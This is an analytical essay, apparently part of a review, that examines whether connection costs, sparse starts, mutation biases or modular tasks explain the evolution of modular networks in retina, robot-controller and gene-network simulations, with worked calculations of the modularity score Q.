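Espinosa-Soto tested the correction on the ten-gene random networks described earlier, whose mean optimised Q was about twice as high with 20 connections as with 50. After conversion to z-scores, the mean was 0.008 for the sparse networks and 0.052 for the dense ones, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both cases, and the difference between the two distributions was not statistically significant.

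The raw scores also fit the theory surprisingly well. Under Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula, Q is proportional to √((1 − p)/p) for a fixed number of nodes, where p is the density. The density is 0.2 with 20 connections and 0.5 with 50, so Q should be twice as high in the sparse networks. The observed ratio of mean Q values is 2.06. The formula was meant for large undirected networks, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

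The z-score also corrects for the wider spread of fixed-partition Q in sparse networks. After normalisation, the standard deviation was 1.02 in the sparse networks and 1.00 in the dense ones.

The gap in Q between a division chosen in advance and the best division is wider in larger networks. In the random graph of 200 nodes, an arbitrary division into halves would typically have a Q within a few hundredths of zero, whereas the best division has a Q of almost 0.5. If evolved networks of that size had a Q of 0.2 for a division set in advance by the task, that would be far more than sparsity produces by chance, even though 0.2 would be unremarkable for the best division.

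### Which score to use

The z-score subtracts the effect of sparsity on Q, which the sparsity argument relies on. Suppose a connection cost reduces ten-gene networks from 50 connections to 20 and leaves those 20 in random places. The optimised Q doubles, while the z-score stays near zero. The cost has made the networks more modular as measured by Q, entirely through sparsity.

The simplest form of the modularity–sparsity hypothesis predicts a z-score near zero, so finding one doesn't count against it. For example, when Espinosa-Soto made his gene networks sparser while selecting for a single pattern of gene activity, their z-scores did not rise. He concluded that sparsity adds nothing beyond random expectation. That is a fair conclusion, but someone who explains the modularity by that random expectation would have predicted the same result. Raw Q is the right score for testing whether a connection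 cost makes networks modular by any route. We need the z-score to test whether selection arranged the connections into modules, rather than just reducing their number.

There is also disagreement about whether modules that arise by chance count as modules. One argument for counting them is that a mutation's effects depend on how a network is wired, not on how the wiring came about. If few connections leave a cluster, a change inside it is likely to have little effect elsewhere, even if the cluster arose by chance.

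But the best division of a random network may be a poor guide to its working parts. McDiarmid and Skerman proved that removing a given share of a network's connections changes the optimised Q by less than twice that share, so losing one connection in 50 changes it by less than 0.04. They also describe a case showing that the best division is less stable, because a single connection between two tightly connected groups can determine whether it separates or merges them. A population could therefore keep a high Q for many generations while the modules that the algorithm reports keep changing, which would make it hard for evolution to build a function on any one of them.

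When the task has known parts, a better test is the z-score of Q for the fixed partition into those parts, because it involves no search that could pick out clusters that arose by chance. But this score misses modules that don't match the parts the experimenter chose. Espinosa-Soto uses the fixed partition when a theory predicts which genes should group together, and the optimised score otherwise.

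The z-score has its own problems, one of which is that it depends on the size of the network. McDiarmid and Skerman showed that the standard deviation of a random graph's Q shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of nodes. If two networks exceed their random means by the same amount, but one has four times as many nodes, the larger one's z-score will be about twice as high or more. Comparing z-scores between networks of very different sizes can therefore be as misleading as comparing raw Q.

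The search algorithm also affects the measured Q. Brandes and colleagues proved that finding the best division is computationally hard, so a reported optimised Q is usually the best value an approximate method found. Using the same method on the random copies helps, but Reichardt and Bornholdt warn that the comparison still depends on the algorithm, which may work better on some kinds of network than on others.

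The choice of random copies can also bias the result. A network that solves the retina task has to connect enough pixels to its output, using only connections between neighbouring layers. Exchanging the ends of connections freely would break the layer structure, and even an exchange that respects the layers can cut some pixels off from the output. Copies that fall into separate pieces tend to have a high Q, which raises the random mean and lowers the z-score of the working network. A fairer comparison would only include copies that keep the layers and give every pixel a path to the output. Most of these copies would still fail the task, so the comparison would not show how modular the networks that solve it usually are.

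## Evolution experiments with a connection cost

Random graphs perform no task, so they cannot show whether sparsity makes a working network modular. The retina experiments of Clune and colleagues come closer to testing this, because they select networks for correct answers and vary only whether connections have a cost.

### The retina result

After 25,000 generations, Clune and colleagues measured the optimised Q of the best-performing network from each of the 50 runs per treatment. The median was 0.42 with a connection cost and 0.18 without one (rank test, p < 10⁻⁸). For comparison, a retina network with all 106 connections has a Q of about 0.08, and the 14-connection network that keeps the left and right pixels separate until the output has a Q of 0.52.

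The runs with a connection cost varied considerably. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their median modularity (Q) was 0.25 to 0.45, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for the runs without a cost. In 56 per cent of the runs with a cost, the best division into two modules put the left and right pixels in different modules, which never happened without a cost. In a press release, Clune said that modules appear immediately once there is a cost, and that "without a cost, modules never form". The second claim fits these results better than the first, since 44 per cent of the runs with a cost did not separate the two halves of the retina.

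The networks that evolved with a connection cost also performed better. Their median performance was 100 per cent, while networks selected on performance alone had a median of 98 per cent, or about five wrong answers in 256. The 98 per cent is less impressive given that always answering "no" is right 75 per cent of the time. The answer is "yes" only when both sides contain an object. Eight of the 16 possible patterns on each side count as objects, so this happens in 8 × 8 = 64 of the 256 cases.

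In a separate experiment with shorter runs of 5,000 generations, Clune and colleagues needed 110 runs to get 50 perfect networks with a connection cost, and 320 runs without one. The networks evolved with a cost also adapted faster when the task changed from "both sides" to "either side".

According to the paper's supplement, networks that evolved with a connection cost had fewer connections, fewer nodes and a shorter total wiring length than those that evolved without one. This supports the first premise of the sparsity argument, that a cost removes connections. But Clune and colleagues report the raw modularity score Q, which rises as networks lose connections even if the remaining ones are placed at random. Their scores therefore show that the cost made networks more modular, but not whether they were more modular than their sparsity would predict.

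### Why performance alone left the networks dense

The networks started out fairly dense. According to Mengistu and colleagues, who copied the procedure, each network began with between 20 and 100 connections, chosen at random. The average was therefore about 60 of the 106 possible connections, a density of 0.57.

Mutation added connections as often as it removed them. Without selection, every number of connections would eventually become equally common, as would every arrangement of a given number. The runs lasted 25,000 generations, long enough for this drift to cover most of the range. Random networks with the same number of connections are therefore a reasonable baseline for these runs, at least where selection doesn't favor some of the networks over others.

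The connection cost steadily pushes networks towards sparsity. In each generation, the algorithm pools the parents with their offspring, ranks the pool by which networks beat which, and keeps the best 1,000. Among networks with the same performance, the one with the lower connection cost wins whenever the cost counts. This doesn't have to ruin performance, because when the cost counts, a low-cost network that makes mistakes and a higher-cost one that makes none cannot beat each other, so both can survive.

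This also explains why the strength of the cost mattered little. Clune and colleagues varied from 10 to 100 per cent the share of comparisons in which the cost counted, and modularity was significantly higher than without a cost at every setting. The strength did matter when the task kept switching between the two versions of the retina problem, where most of the evolved networks performed poorly if the cost counted in every comparison.

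Ellefsen and colleagues found that a connection cost also produced modules when networks had to learn new skills during their lifetimes. Clune and colleagues mention that another group, which had read an early version of their paper, found the same effect when it evolved the layout of connections on computer chips.

### Separating the number of connections from their length

Adding any second objective lets a network survive without being among the best performers, and the extra diversity might help evolution find modular networks. To test this, Clune and colleagues gave each network a random number in place of a cost and selected for high numbers. Networks evolved with a real connection cost were significantly more modular and performed significantly better than those evolved with random numbers, so the effect depends on the objective being a cost.

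The default length cost penalises both the number of connections and their length. To separate the two, Clune and colleagues also tested the number-only cost, and a length cost with the pixel positions shuffled at the start of each run.

| What selection favoured | Median Q | 95% interval for the median | Median performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance only | 0.18 | 0.16–0.19 | 98% |
| Performance and short connections | 0.42 | 0.25–0.45 | 100% |
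| Performance and few connections | 0.36 | 0.22–0.40 | 100% |
| Performance and short connections, pixels shuffled | 0.35 | 0.34–0.38 | 100% |

A cost on the number of connections alone raised median Q by 0.18, three-quarters as much as the length cost did. The difference between the two costs was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

A cost on the number of connections slightly favours the 11-connection retina network, which sends every pixel to one node, over the more modular 14-connection one, but the length cost favours the 14-connection network. The pixels sit in a row at positions from −3.5 to 3.5, the output sits four units above the middle of the row, and the other nodes are placed to minimise the total cost. The squared distances from the eight pixels to the middle of the row add up to 42, so connecting them all to one node costs at least that much. Connecting the four pixels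 on one side to a node above the middle of that side costs only 5, plus the cost of the vertical distance. Over all connections, the 11-connection network costs about 47 and the 14-connection network about 22. The length cost therefore favours separating left from right even in networks that do not perform the task.

Shuffling the pixels can remove that reward. If left and right pixels alternate along the row, the network with separate halves has a connection cost of about 50, slightly more than the network without them. The shuffled runs still produced a median Q of 0.35, and the modules in many of the evolved networks matched the left and right halves of the task.

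However, shuffling does not remove the preference for short connections. Short connections can still combine neighbouring pixels, even if those pixels no longer belong to the same half of the task, so the length cost could still have produced some clusters. The number-only treatment is the better control because position does not affect it. Together, the two treatments show that modules can evolve without short wiring or a layout that matches the task.

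These results don't rule out an additional effect of locality. Both medians are 0.06 or 0.07 lower than under the default cost, and the interval around the default median is so wide that 50 runs could easily miss a real difference of that size. There is also a clear difference in what the nodes did. With the default length cost, 39 per cent of the runs produced one node that solved the left half of the task perfectly and another that solved the right half, compared with only 10 per cent under a cost on the number of connections. Clune and colleagues call this a minor difference, but it suggests that placing the pixels of each half next to each other helped evolution build a clean detector for each half, even though it did little for Q.

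### What the number-only cost leaves open

In the press release, the researchers say that evolution produces modules because modular designs have fewer and shorter connections. But modular networks do not always have fewer connections. Two fully connected groups of five nodes, joined by one connection, have 21 connections in total, while a star of ten nodes, whose Q is 0, has nine. If a cost on the number of connections produces modules, it must do so in some way other than by favoring modular designs in general.

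A connection cost can raise modularity by making networks sparser, because removing connections raises the Q that a network is likely to have by chance. The cost may also favour modules because of what the networks have to compute. If a task has two separate halves, the solution that performs well with the fewest connections may be to use two modules.

Both routes predict a rise in raw Q in the number-only treatment, so distinguishing them there requires a z-score. A task that requires every pixel at once has no halves to separate, so it offers another comparison. The connection cost raised modularity on such a task too, but to a lower level than on the retina task.

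### Random networks at each cost

Clune and colleagues generated random networks without regard to performance and found that those with a lower total cost tended to be more modular, as the second premise predicts. But this result does not show how modular an evolved network should be at a particular cost, and the cost they used combines the number of connections with their length.

Mengistu and colleagues made a fuller version of the comparison for a different task, using networks with 58 possible connections. They plotted the distribution of Q at each cost for the random networks described earlier and added their evolved networks to the plot. All the networks that evolved with a connection cost had low cost and high modularity, while those selected on performance alone were spread over the region of high cost and low modularity.

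This is close to the baseline that the retina result lacks, because it shows random and evolved networks side by side. However, Mengistu and colleagues describe only the regions in which the evolved networks fall, and the sparsity argument depends on comparing an evolved network with random networks that have the same connection cost. Sparsity would be enough to explain an evolved network whose modularity is typical of that group, but not one whose modularity is much higher.

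Each treatment in that study had 30 runs, each with a population of 1,000 and 25,000 generations. The task was a logic problem that a network could solve in three stages, by checking whether both inputs in each neighbouring pair were on, then whether exactly one of each two neighbouring results was true, and then whether both final results were true. The connection cost counted in every comparison. A further objective rewarded networks for giving different answers from the rest of the population, because without it neither treatment reliably produced working networks.

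Performance-only networks might have stayed non-modular because they began dense. Mengistu and colleagues drew the number of starting connections from the same range as Clune and colleagues, 20 to 100, but their networks had room for only 58. Any draw of 58 or more produced a fully connected network, so more than half of the networks started that way. Mengistu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 11 to 20 starting connections. The networks evolved with a cost were again significantly more modular than those evolved without one. A sparse start is evidently not enough to produce the same modularity if nothing keeps the networks sparse afterwards.

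In another treatment, they selected for performance, low cost and *low* modularity at the same time. The evolved networks were not significantly more modular than those selected on performance alone (p = 0.23), although they still solved more of the task's subproblems. Selecting for low cost therefore does not force networks to become modular if another pressure opposes modularity.

That result is consistent with the sparsity argument, which requires only that modular networks be more common in the sparse region. It would be evidence against the stronger claim that every sparse network able to do the task is modular. The strength of that evidence depends on how sparse these networks became, because selection against modularity might also have kept their connection costs higher than in the ordinary cost treatment.

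### Searching for networks that solve the task

Most random networks cannot do the task, so their modularity may be a poor guide to the modularity of those that can. Sampling random networks and counting how many of the successful ones are modular at each density would avoid this problem. This does not work on the retina task, because Clune and colleagues found no good network among their two billion random ones.

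The best score they report for a random network, 62 correct answers out of 256 patterns (24.2 per cent), is not credible if performance is the percentage of correct answers. A network that always answers "yes" gets 64 patterns right, and one that always answers "no" gets 192. Always answering "no" only takes an output node whose negative threshold outweighs its incoming signals, and two billion random networks should include a great many of these.

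The figure of 62 may be the number of wrong answers, but this is a guess, since the paper describes it as the number of correct answers. If so, the best random network answered 194 patterns correctly, two more than a network that always outputs "no". It is safer to conclude that the 24.2 per cent figure does not measure how far random sampling fell short of evolution.

There could be many solvers even though none appeared in two billion samples. They could make up about one in a billion networks, and even if their share were one in 10²⁰, the space of 10⁹⁰ networks would contain about 10⁷⁰ of them.

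Sampling evenly from that space would also be a poor way to study sparse networks. Each connection can be absent or have one of four weights, so it is present in four-fifths of all the networks. The average network has about 85 of its 106 connections, and networks with only 30 or 40 would almost never turn up. Mutation in the evolution experiments, however, does not favour dense networks. Learning what evolution is likely to find at a given density would require sampling the solvers at that density separately.

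### The map of the best networks

Clune and colleagues used a different search to look for solvers. It favoured both networks that performed well and networks whose combination of cost and modularity was far from any already found. This kept it moving into unexplored areas, whereas an ordinary evolutionary search follows improvements in performance and may never visit large parts of the range. After 30 runs, they mapped the performance of the best network found at each combination of cost and modularity (Q).

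Networks with perfect performance occurred throughout the map. Many had a high cost and a low Q, so selection on performance alone does not push a population out of that area. This helps explain why such populations did not become modular even though the task has two separate halves.

The pattern changed at a cost of about 125. Below that level, perfect networks with lower costs tended to be more modular, and the lowest-cost ones were all highly modular. For comparison, a fully connected retina network has a cost of about 360 under the length measure, and the 14-connection network with separate halves has a cost of about 22. Many of the runs with a connection cost ended in the low-cost, modular region, but none of the performance-only runs did.

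Each point on the map shows only the best network found there, so the map does not show how common such networks are. A point with one perfect network among a trillion poor ones would have the same colour as a point where half the networks are perfect. The search also deliberately spreads its effort across the map, so the number of networks it tries in an area does not reflect how many exist there.

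Clune and colleagues describe the map as a sampling of the probability of finding a good network in each area. That is true in a limited sense, since a good network that the search found repeatedly is presumably easier to find than one it missed. But to test the third premise, that search tends to find what is common, we would need to know what proportion of the networks that solve the task at each density are modular. The evidence for that premise on the retina task therefore remains indirect.

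In the map, the networks that performed perfectly at the lowest connection cost were modular. If the map is complete at that end, the reason may be that a network with so low a connection cost cannot do this task without separating its halves. Evolution would then find only modular solvers at that cost, however common modular networks are among random ones. The sparsity argument is somewhat different, because it assumes that low-cost non-modular solvers exist and that evolution usually misses them because modular ones outnumber them. The map is not enough to confirm that such solvers are impossible, because the search might have missed some.

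The geometry of the retina also affects the map. The cost axis measures squared length, and the pixels are in their usual order, so networks that combine neighbouring pixels have low connection costs for reasons unrelated to sparsity. The 11-connection network is sparser than the modular 14-connection one but has more than twice its connection cost. A map with the number of connections on its axis would show more clearly what sparse solvers look like.

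Another possibility is that sparse networks perform better if they are modular. Tosh and McNally (2015), in *The relative efficiency of modular and non-modular networks of different size*, compared modular and non-modular networks with the same low density. In small to medium-sized networks, the modular ones were much more efficient. The need to save energy could therefore lead to modularity indirectly, by keeping networks sparse enough for selection on performance to favour modules.

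This explanation and the sparsity argument make different predictions at a fixed density. If modular networks are only more common, solvers with 30 connections should be about as modular as random networks with the same number of connections and a path from every pixel to the output. If modular networks also perform better, solvers should be more modular than those random networks. An experiment could start with perfect retina networks that have 30 connections, repeatedly move one connection, and keep only the changes that leave performance perfect. The Q of the networks it visits would show how modular solvers are at that density without a cost on length or any selection for modularity.

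## Experiments that make networks sparse without a cost

Besides making networks sparse, a connection cost lets a network with few connections survive even when it makes mistakes, and a cost that depends on length also favours some arrangements of connections over others. If sparsity is what makes networks modular, networks that become sparse in another way should become modular too. Researchers have tried starting evolution from sparse networks, making mutation remove connections more often than it adds them, and changing how mutation alters connection strengths.

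### Starting from sparse networks

Bernatskiy and Bongard (2015), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Structural Modularity and Sparsity for Faster Network Evolution*, filled the first population with sparse networks. Under selection for performance and a low connection cost, modularity evolved faster from this start than from dense networks. This does not show that sparsity can replace the cost, because the cost acted on both groups and would also have pushed the dense one towards sparsity.

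The same work included a version without a connection cost. According to a later summary in *Evolving morphology automatically reformulates the problem of designing modular control* (Bernatskiy and Bongard, 2018), starting with sparse networks can cause modularity to evolve even when nothing selects against connections, but modularity then tends to decline late in the run.

Part of the early rise may be a property of Q itself. Bernatskiy and Bongard make a sparse network by applying one mutation to an empty network, which gives it exactly one connection. Such a network has an optimised Q of 0, because the module that holds the only connection scores 1 − 1. A second connection that shares no node with the first raises Q to 0.5, and a third separate one raises it to 0.67. Q therefore climbs steeply with the first few connections, whether or not they help with the task, and falls again when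 further connections join the pieces together.

Nothing in this set-up keeps the networks sparse. Mutation adds connections as often as it removes them, but a network with one connection can lose only that one and can gain others in many places. Without a cost, the number of connections will tend to drift upwards, which would explain why the modularity did not last and why starting with sparse networks was not enough in the experiments of Mengistu and colleagues.

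### When no sparse network can do the task

Starting with sparse networks can also do harm. Bernatskiy and Bongard (2017), in *Choice of robot morphology can prohibit modular control and disrupt evolution*, showed this with a simulated robot called an Arrowbot, which resembles a signpost with several arrows. It has N segments stacked on a fixed base. Each segment turns relative to the one below it and has to point at its own target. The controller is a network that links 2N sensors directly to N motors. Half of the sensors measure the joint angles, and the other half the target directions. The network has 2N² possible connections, or 18 for a robot with three segments and 200 for one with ten.

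The same task can have a modular solution or none, depending on where the target sensors are. If each sensor is mounted on the segment that must point at its target, it measures how far that segment is from pointing the right way. Each motor then needs only its own sensor, so N connections are enough, and they form N separate pieces.

If all the target sensors sit on the fixed base, they measure only where the targets are, but each motor's command must also depend on which way its segment is facing. Bernatskiy and Bongard proved that any controller that solves the task with this body must join all 3N sensors and motors into one connected network, which takes at least 3N − 1 connections. In one controller with this minimum number, each motor adds the reading of its own target sensor, subtracts the reading for the segment below, and subtracts the angle of its own joint. A ten-segment robot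 therefore needs 29 connections with this body, a density of 0.145, compared with 10 connections and a density of 0.05 with the other body.

Evolution was run 50 times for each combination of body, robot size and starting population. Each run had a population of 50 networks and lasted 500 generations, and the number of connections always counted as a cost. The random starting networks had about two-thirds of their possible connections, while the sparse ones had a single connection. With the sensors on the segments, evolution found a controller with almost no error within 30 generations in every run. With the sensors on the base, it did much worse, especially from the sparse start, where none of the 50 runs improved on its initial error.

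Bernatskiy and Bongard attribute the failure to local optima, which are solutions that every small change makes worse. The problem appears at the first step from an empty network. In each test, all the segments start at an angle of zero, and one has a target at an angle of 1. If the sensors sit on the segments, a single connection from the top segment's target sensor to its motor lowers the error, because the segment turns until the sensor reads zero. If the sensors sit on the base, the same connection raises the error, because the reading never changes and the segment keeps turning past its target. A connection from a joint sensor does nothing as long as the joints are at zero. So with sensors on the base, no single connection reduces the error, though a suitable pair would. With a connection cost, selection discards a network that has gained one connection that is useless on its own, usually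 before it can gain the second.

This is a practical limit on the fourth premise of the sparsity argument, that enough of the modular networks in the sparse region also solve the task. When the task needs a well-connected network, a population that starts sparse and is penalized for connections can stay in a region that contains no solutions.

The result also depends on a strict definition of modularity. Bernatskiy and Bongard count a controller as modular only if it falls into separate pieces. The 29-connection controller for ten segments does not, but it is still highly modular by the usual measure, Q. We can divide it into five groups, each with the sensors and motors of two neighbouring segments. This keeps 25 of the 29 connections inside groups, and the expected share is 0.20, so Q is 0.66, compared with 0.9 for a controller made of ten separate pairs. The task therefore rules out separate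 modules but still has a highly modular solution, because a controller this sparse is easy to cut into large pieces.

### Turning the cost down to zero

In 2018, Bernatskiy and Bongard let the robot's body evolve along with its controller, so that a body that allows separate modules could emerge. They varied the share of comparisons in which the number of connections counted, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5, and ran evolution 100 times at each setting. Robots with three, five and ten segments evolved for 600, 1,600 and 4,000 generations respectively.

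From dense starting populations, the error fell sharply only as the share of comparisons that counted the cost approached 100 per cent. Evolution reliably found the body with sensors on the segments only when every comparison counted the cost. But Clune and colleagues found that the cost made retina networks more modular even when it counted in a tenth of comparisons. The two algorithms differ in several ways, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

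From sparse starting populations, evolution approached this body at every setting, including the one with no cost. In the three-segment robots, a sparse start without a cost led to about the same final error as a dense start with a cost in every comparison. This is the most direct evidence that sparsity can replace the cost, but it concerns the robots' error and the body they evolved, not the modularity of their controllers. A good controller with few connections is likely to be modular when the sensors sit on the segments, but that is a consequence of the task.

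The advantage of a sparse start shrank as the robots gained segments. Bernatskiy and Bongard had expected this, because in their earlier work modularity declined late in the run, and harder tasks take more generations to solve. Unlike a sparse start, which affects only where evolution begins, a connection cost acts in every generation, so it can keep working for as long as the task takes.

### Mutations that remove connections

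A bias in mutation also acts in every generation. Clune and colleagues evolved retina networks without a connection cost and made mutations up to ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one. This did not make the networks sparser, and it did not make them modular. At every level of bias, they were significantly less modular and performed significantly worse than networks that evolved with a connection cost and no bias.

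The bias had surprisingly little effect. If a network had a 20 per cent chance of losing a connection in each generation and a 2 per cent chance of gaining one, then without selection it would have a net loss of about one connection every five or six generations. A network that started with 60 connections would have almost none after about 330 generations, and would then be empty about nine-tenths of the time. The retina runs lasted 25,000 generations and the networks kept their connections, so selection must have eliminated most of the offspring that lost them.

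The retina networks are probably sensitive to losing connections because their weights come in large steps. Removing a connection can shift the total that reaches a node by 1 or 2, which can reverse the node's output for any pattern where the total was close to zero. A dense network that gets most of the 256 patterns right may depend on many such totals, even if a network with far fewer connections could do the task.

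Another possible reason is that frequent removals favour redundancy, which requires more connections. If a network has several connections that do the same job, its offspring can lose one and still perform well. Clune and colleagues did not test this, so it is only a guess.

A connection cost overcomes the same obstacle by letting a sparser network survive despite its errors until later mutations can correct them. Biased mutation produces many sparse networks with such errors but doesn't help them survive.

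This control is weak evidence against the modularity–sparsity hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts that networks become modular when they become sparse, but the networks in this control never became sparse.

Tosh found a related obstacle when he let the connections of feed-forward networks evolve in small steps under selection for computational efficiency alone. Under many different settings, every simulation ended in a non-modular local optimum. A modular state with high performance existed, but the population could not reach it by small steps.

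### A removal bias that works in gene networks

In some models of gene networks, a mutation bias does keep networks sparse. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner used one in their 2010 simulations, and *Why don't the modules dominate* (2018) examines a reconstruction of the same kind of model. In each generation, every gene has a 5 per cent chance of mutating, and a gene that mutates either loses or gains one regulator. If the network has N genes and the gene has r regulators, the chance that it loses one is

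$$\frac{4r}{4r + N - r}$$

In a network of ten genes, a mutation to a gene with two regulators removes one with probability 8/(8 + 8), so losses and gains are equally likely. The chance of a loss is 80 per cent for a gene with five regulators and 31 per cent for a gene with one. Mutation therefore moves each gene towards about two regulators, which gives the whole network a density of about 0.2. The networks become sparse without emptying, because a gene with few regulators is more likely to gain one than to lose one.

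This bias is weaker than the strongest one Clune and colleagues used. Losses are ten times as likely as gains only when a gene has more than seven regulators out of a possible ten. The difference in outcome must therefore come from something other than the strength of the bias, and it may come from the task. A gene only has to end up active or inactive in one or two patterns, and one regulator can often do this as well as several that push it the same way. A retina network has to get 256 patterns right, so it probably has fewer connections it can lose without harm.

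These simulations combine a mutational bias that keeps the whole network sparse with selection for two patterns of gene activity, so they do not show that sparsity produces modules. The bias acts regardless of which genes a connection joins, while selection for both patterns acts against connections between genes that switch activity between the patterns and genes that do not. Testing what sparsity contributes requires changing the number of connections separately from the number of patterns, as Espinosa-Soto later did.

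### Mutations that shrink connections

In most simulations, mutation adds a random number to the weight, or strength, of a connection. Friedlander and colleagues call this the sum rule. They instead used a product rule, in which mutation multiplies the weight by a random number.

The two rules affect large weights similarly but small weights very differently. Suppose the random numbers have a standard deviation of 0.1, with a mean of 0 for the sum rule and 1 for the product rule. A weight of 1 typically ends up between 0.9 and 1.1 under either rule. A weight of 0.01 typically ends up between −0.09 and 0.11 under the sum rule, so one mutation can make it ten times as strong. Under the product rule, it typically ends up between 0.009 and 0.011, so a weak connection stays weak for a long time, and one with a weight of exactly zero can never return.

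The product rule also tends to weaken connections. Mutation is as likely to multiply a weight by 0.5 as by 1.5, but doing both leaves the weight at 0.75 of its original value. Without this bias, weak connections still change very little, so Friedlander and colleagues got the same results with random factors that were as likely to double a weight as to halve it.

They justify the product rule with the physics of binding. Mutations in a protein or a stretch of DNA change the energy with which molecules bind, and the changes from several mutations roughly add up. The strength of binding depends exponentially on that energy, so the effects on strength multiply. For example, two mutations that each halve the strength together reduce it to a quarter. This argument applies to gene regulation and protein interaction networks, where the case for a connection cost is weakest.

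Their simplest example has two weights, x and y, that should add up to 1. Every point on the line x + y = 1 is an equally good solution, including (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). Under the sum rule, the population spreads out along the line. Under the product rule, it gathers near (0, 1) and (1, 0), the solutions that need only one connection. Selection keeps the population near the line, and mutation moves it along the line quickly when both weights are large and slowly when one is small. Without selection, the product rule would eventually shrink both weights towards zero.

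### Whether the goal had to be modular

Friedlander and colleagues' main model has two layers of connections between D inputs, D middle nodes and D outputs, giving 2D² possible connections. The goal specifies how strongly each output should respond to each input. They evolved populations of 500 networks without a connection cost. They counted a connection as absent if its weight was below 0.1 per cent of the average strength in the goal, because the product rule never reduces a weight exactly to zero.

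Under the product rule, the networks became sparse even when the goal was not modular. When every output had to respond to every input, evolution removed D² − D connections, the most it could remove without harming performance. With three inputs (D = 3), this left 12 of the 18 connections. Under the sum rule, all 18 remained.

The networks became modular only if the goal was modular. When each output had to respond only to its own input, the product rule produced networks of separate chains, each running from one input through one middle node to one output. When the goal consisted of blocks of inputs and outputs, the networks had the same blocks. A nearly modular goal, with weak links between its parts, produced nearly modular networks. The sum rule did not produce modules even with a modular goal.

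The modular goal also made the networks sparser. With three inputs, the separate chains use 6 connections, half as many as the sparsest networks for the goal that mixes its inputs. With ten inputs, the chains use 20 of the 200 possible connections, while the sparsest networks for the mixing goal use 110. The networks being compared under the two goals therefore also differ in density.

We calculate that the full three-input network, with 18 connections, has an optimised Q of 0. One of the 12-connection solutions for the mixed goal keeps all nine connections in the first layer and one for each output in the second, and its optimised Q is 0.17. The three separate chains, with six connections in total, have a Q of 0.67. But any network of nine nodes and six connections has at least three separate pieces, so a random one would often have a high Q too.

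The match with the goal is better evidence that the task matters. Of the 18,564 ways to place six connections in this network, only six, or about one in 3,100, connect each input to its own output and to no other. Selection has to produce one of these, because sparsity alone almost never would.

Modular networks evolve in this experiment because the sparsest solution to a modular goal is modular, even if modular networks are rare among sparse ones, whereas according to the sparsity argument they evolve because they are common among sparse networks. The experiment supports the claim that sparsity can lead to modules without a connection cost, but only when the task already has separate parts.

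### Why shrinking worked where removal did not

The product rule probably succeeded because it removes connections gradually. Shrinking a weight by a tenth changes the output only slightly, and small changes elsewhere can compensate. In this linear model, the population can usually move from a dense network to a sparse one through a continuous range of equally good solutions. In the retina network, by contrast, a connection goes from a weight of 1 or 2 to nothing in a single mutation. Clune and colleagues repeated their main experiments with continuous weights, with similar results, but their mutations added random numbers to the weights instead of multiplying them. Nobody knows whether the product rule would make retina networks sparse without a cost.

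The sum rule can also produce sparse networks if weights cannot be negative. Friedlander and colleagues tested a version in which any mutation that would make a weight negative sets it to zero instead. About half of the mutations to a zero weight leave it at zero, so zeros accumulate. They consider this a special case, since biological networks usually contain both activating and inhibiting connections.

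Even under the product rule, selection could hold connections in place. Simulated populations often stayed at the same level of performance for long periods, with networks that were neither modular nor optimal. For a population to escape, one connection had to weaken while another grew, and modularity fell for a while before it rose again. Selection that was too strict eliminated the networks in between, so populations could not escape effectively from non-modular solutions.

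## Experiments that vary the task

Under the product rule, a goal with separate parts made networks both more modular and sparser, so the effects of the task and of density are hard to tell apart. Two sets of experiments vary the task more deliberately. Clune and colleagues kept their connection cost and replaced the retina task with one that does not split into halves. Espinosa-Soto set the number of connections through the mutation rule instead of a connection cost, and varied how many patterns of gene activity a network had to produce.

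### A retina task without halves

In the non-modular version of the retina task, the network receives the same eight pixels and must determine whether any four of them are on. The task has no separate question about either half of the retina, because the answer depends on all eight pixels.

Networks evolved with a connection cost were still more modular than those selected for performance alone (p = 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁸), but they had a lower Q than networks evolved with a cost on the standard task (p = 0.0011).

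These p-values come from rank tests on groups of 50 runs, so we can use them to estimate roughly how often a run from one group has a higher Q than a run from the other. On the standard task, a run with a connection cost had a higher Q than a run without one in about 83 per cent of pairs. On the non-modular task, the p-value is about as small as the test can return for groups of this size, so nearly every run with a cost must have had a higher Q than nearly every run without one. When both runs had a cost, the one on the standard task had a higher Q than the one on the non-modular task in about 69 per cent of pairs.

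The cost therefore raised Q more consistently on the task without halves, though to a lower level. The sparsity argument predicts a rise here, since it assumes only that sparse networks can perform the task. But these runs used the length cost, which favours clusters of neighbouring pixels on any task, so short wiring may account for some of the rise.

The lower modularity on the non-modular task could reflect either the lack of two separate halves in the task or a difference in connection density, because the experiment did not hold the number of connections equal across the two tasks. Clune and colleagues give connection counts only for the standard task. Either task could have produced the denser networks, depending on what "any four" means.

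Suppose the task is to decide whether at least four of the eight pixels are on, with an "on" pixel entering the network as 1 and an "off" pixel as −1. A single node that gives every pixel the same weight can compute this, so the 11-connection network from the earlier sections solves the task. To decide whether exactly four pixels are on, a network can use one node to detect four or more and another to detect five or more, and each node needs all eight pixels. Joining these two nodes to the output gives a network of 20 connections.

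Under the first reading, networks evolved on the non-modular task could well be sparser than those evolved on the standard one. Sparser networks tend to have a higher Q, so the gap would understate how much the task's two halves add to modularity. Under the second reading, the networks evolved on the non-modular task could be denser, and part of the gap would come from density. A fair test would use z-scores to compare networks from the two tasks that have the same number of connections.

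The 11-connection network has an optimised Q of 0.26, even though the problem it solves has no parts. The 20-connection network scores about 0.16. The best division of the 11-connection network puts the pixels and the node they share in one module, and the three nodes that pass the answer along in the other. A sparse network can therefore score fairly well on Q without any functional modularity.

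### Which pixels share a module

We know which division to look for on the standard task, so functional modularity is a better guide to what the task contributes. With a cost on connection length, the left and right pixels were in different modules in 56 per cent of runs, compared with none without a cost. With a cost on only the number of connections, the figure was 52 per cent, which is not significantly different (p = 0.84).

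Sparsity alone could explain why some division of the network has a high Q, but not why it is a particular one. There are 35 ways to split eight pixels into two groups of four, and only one separates left from right. If the task had no effect on which modules formed, we would expect that split in one or two runs out of 50, or fewer if the groups could be unequal. Under the number-only cost, it appeared in 26 of the 50.

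The length cost is a weaker test, because a row of eight pixels can be cut into two groups of neighbours in only seven places, and a cut in the middle keeps both groups compact. Under the number-only cost, every pixel can connect to any of the eight nodes in the first hidden layer at the same cost. Only the task distinguishes left pixels from right ones, so the division must come from the task.

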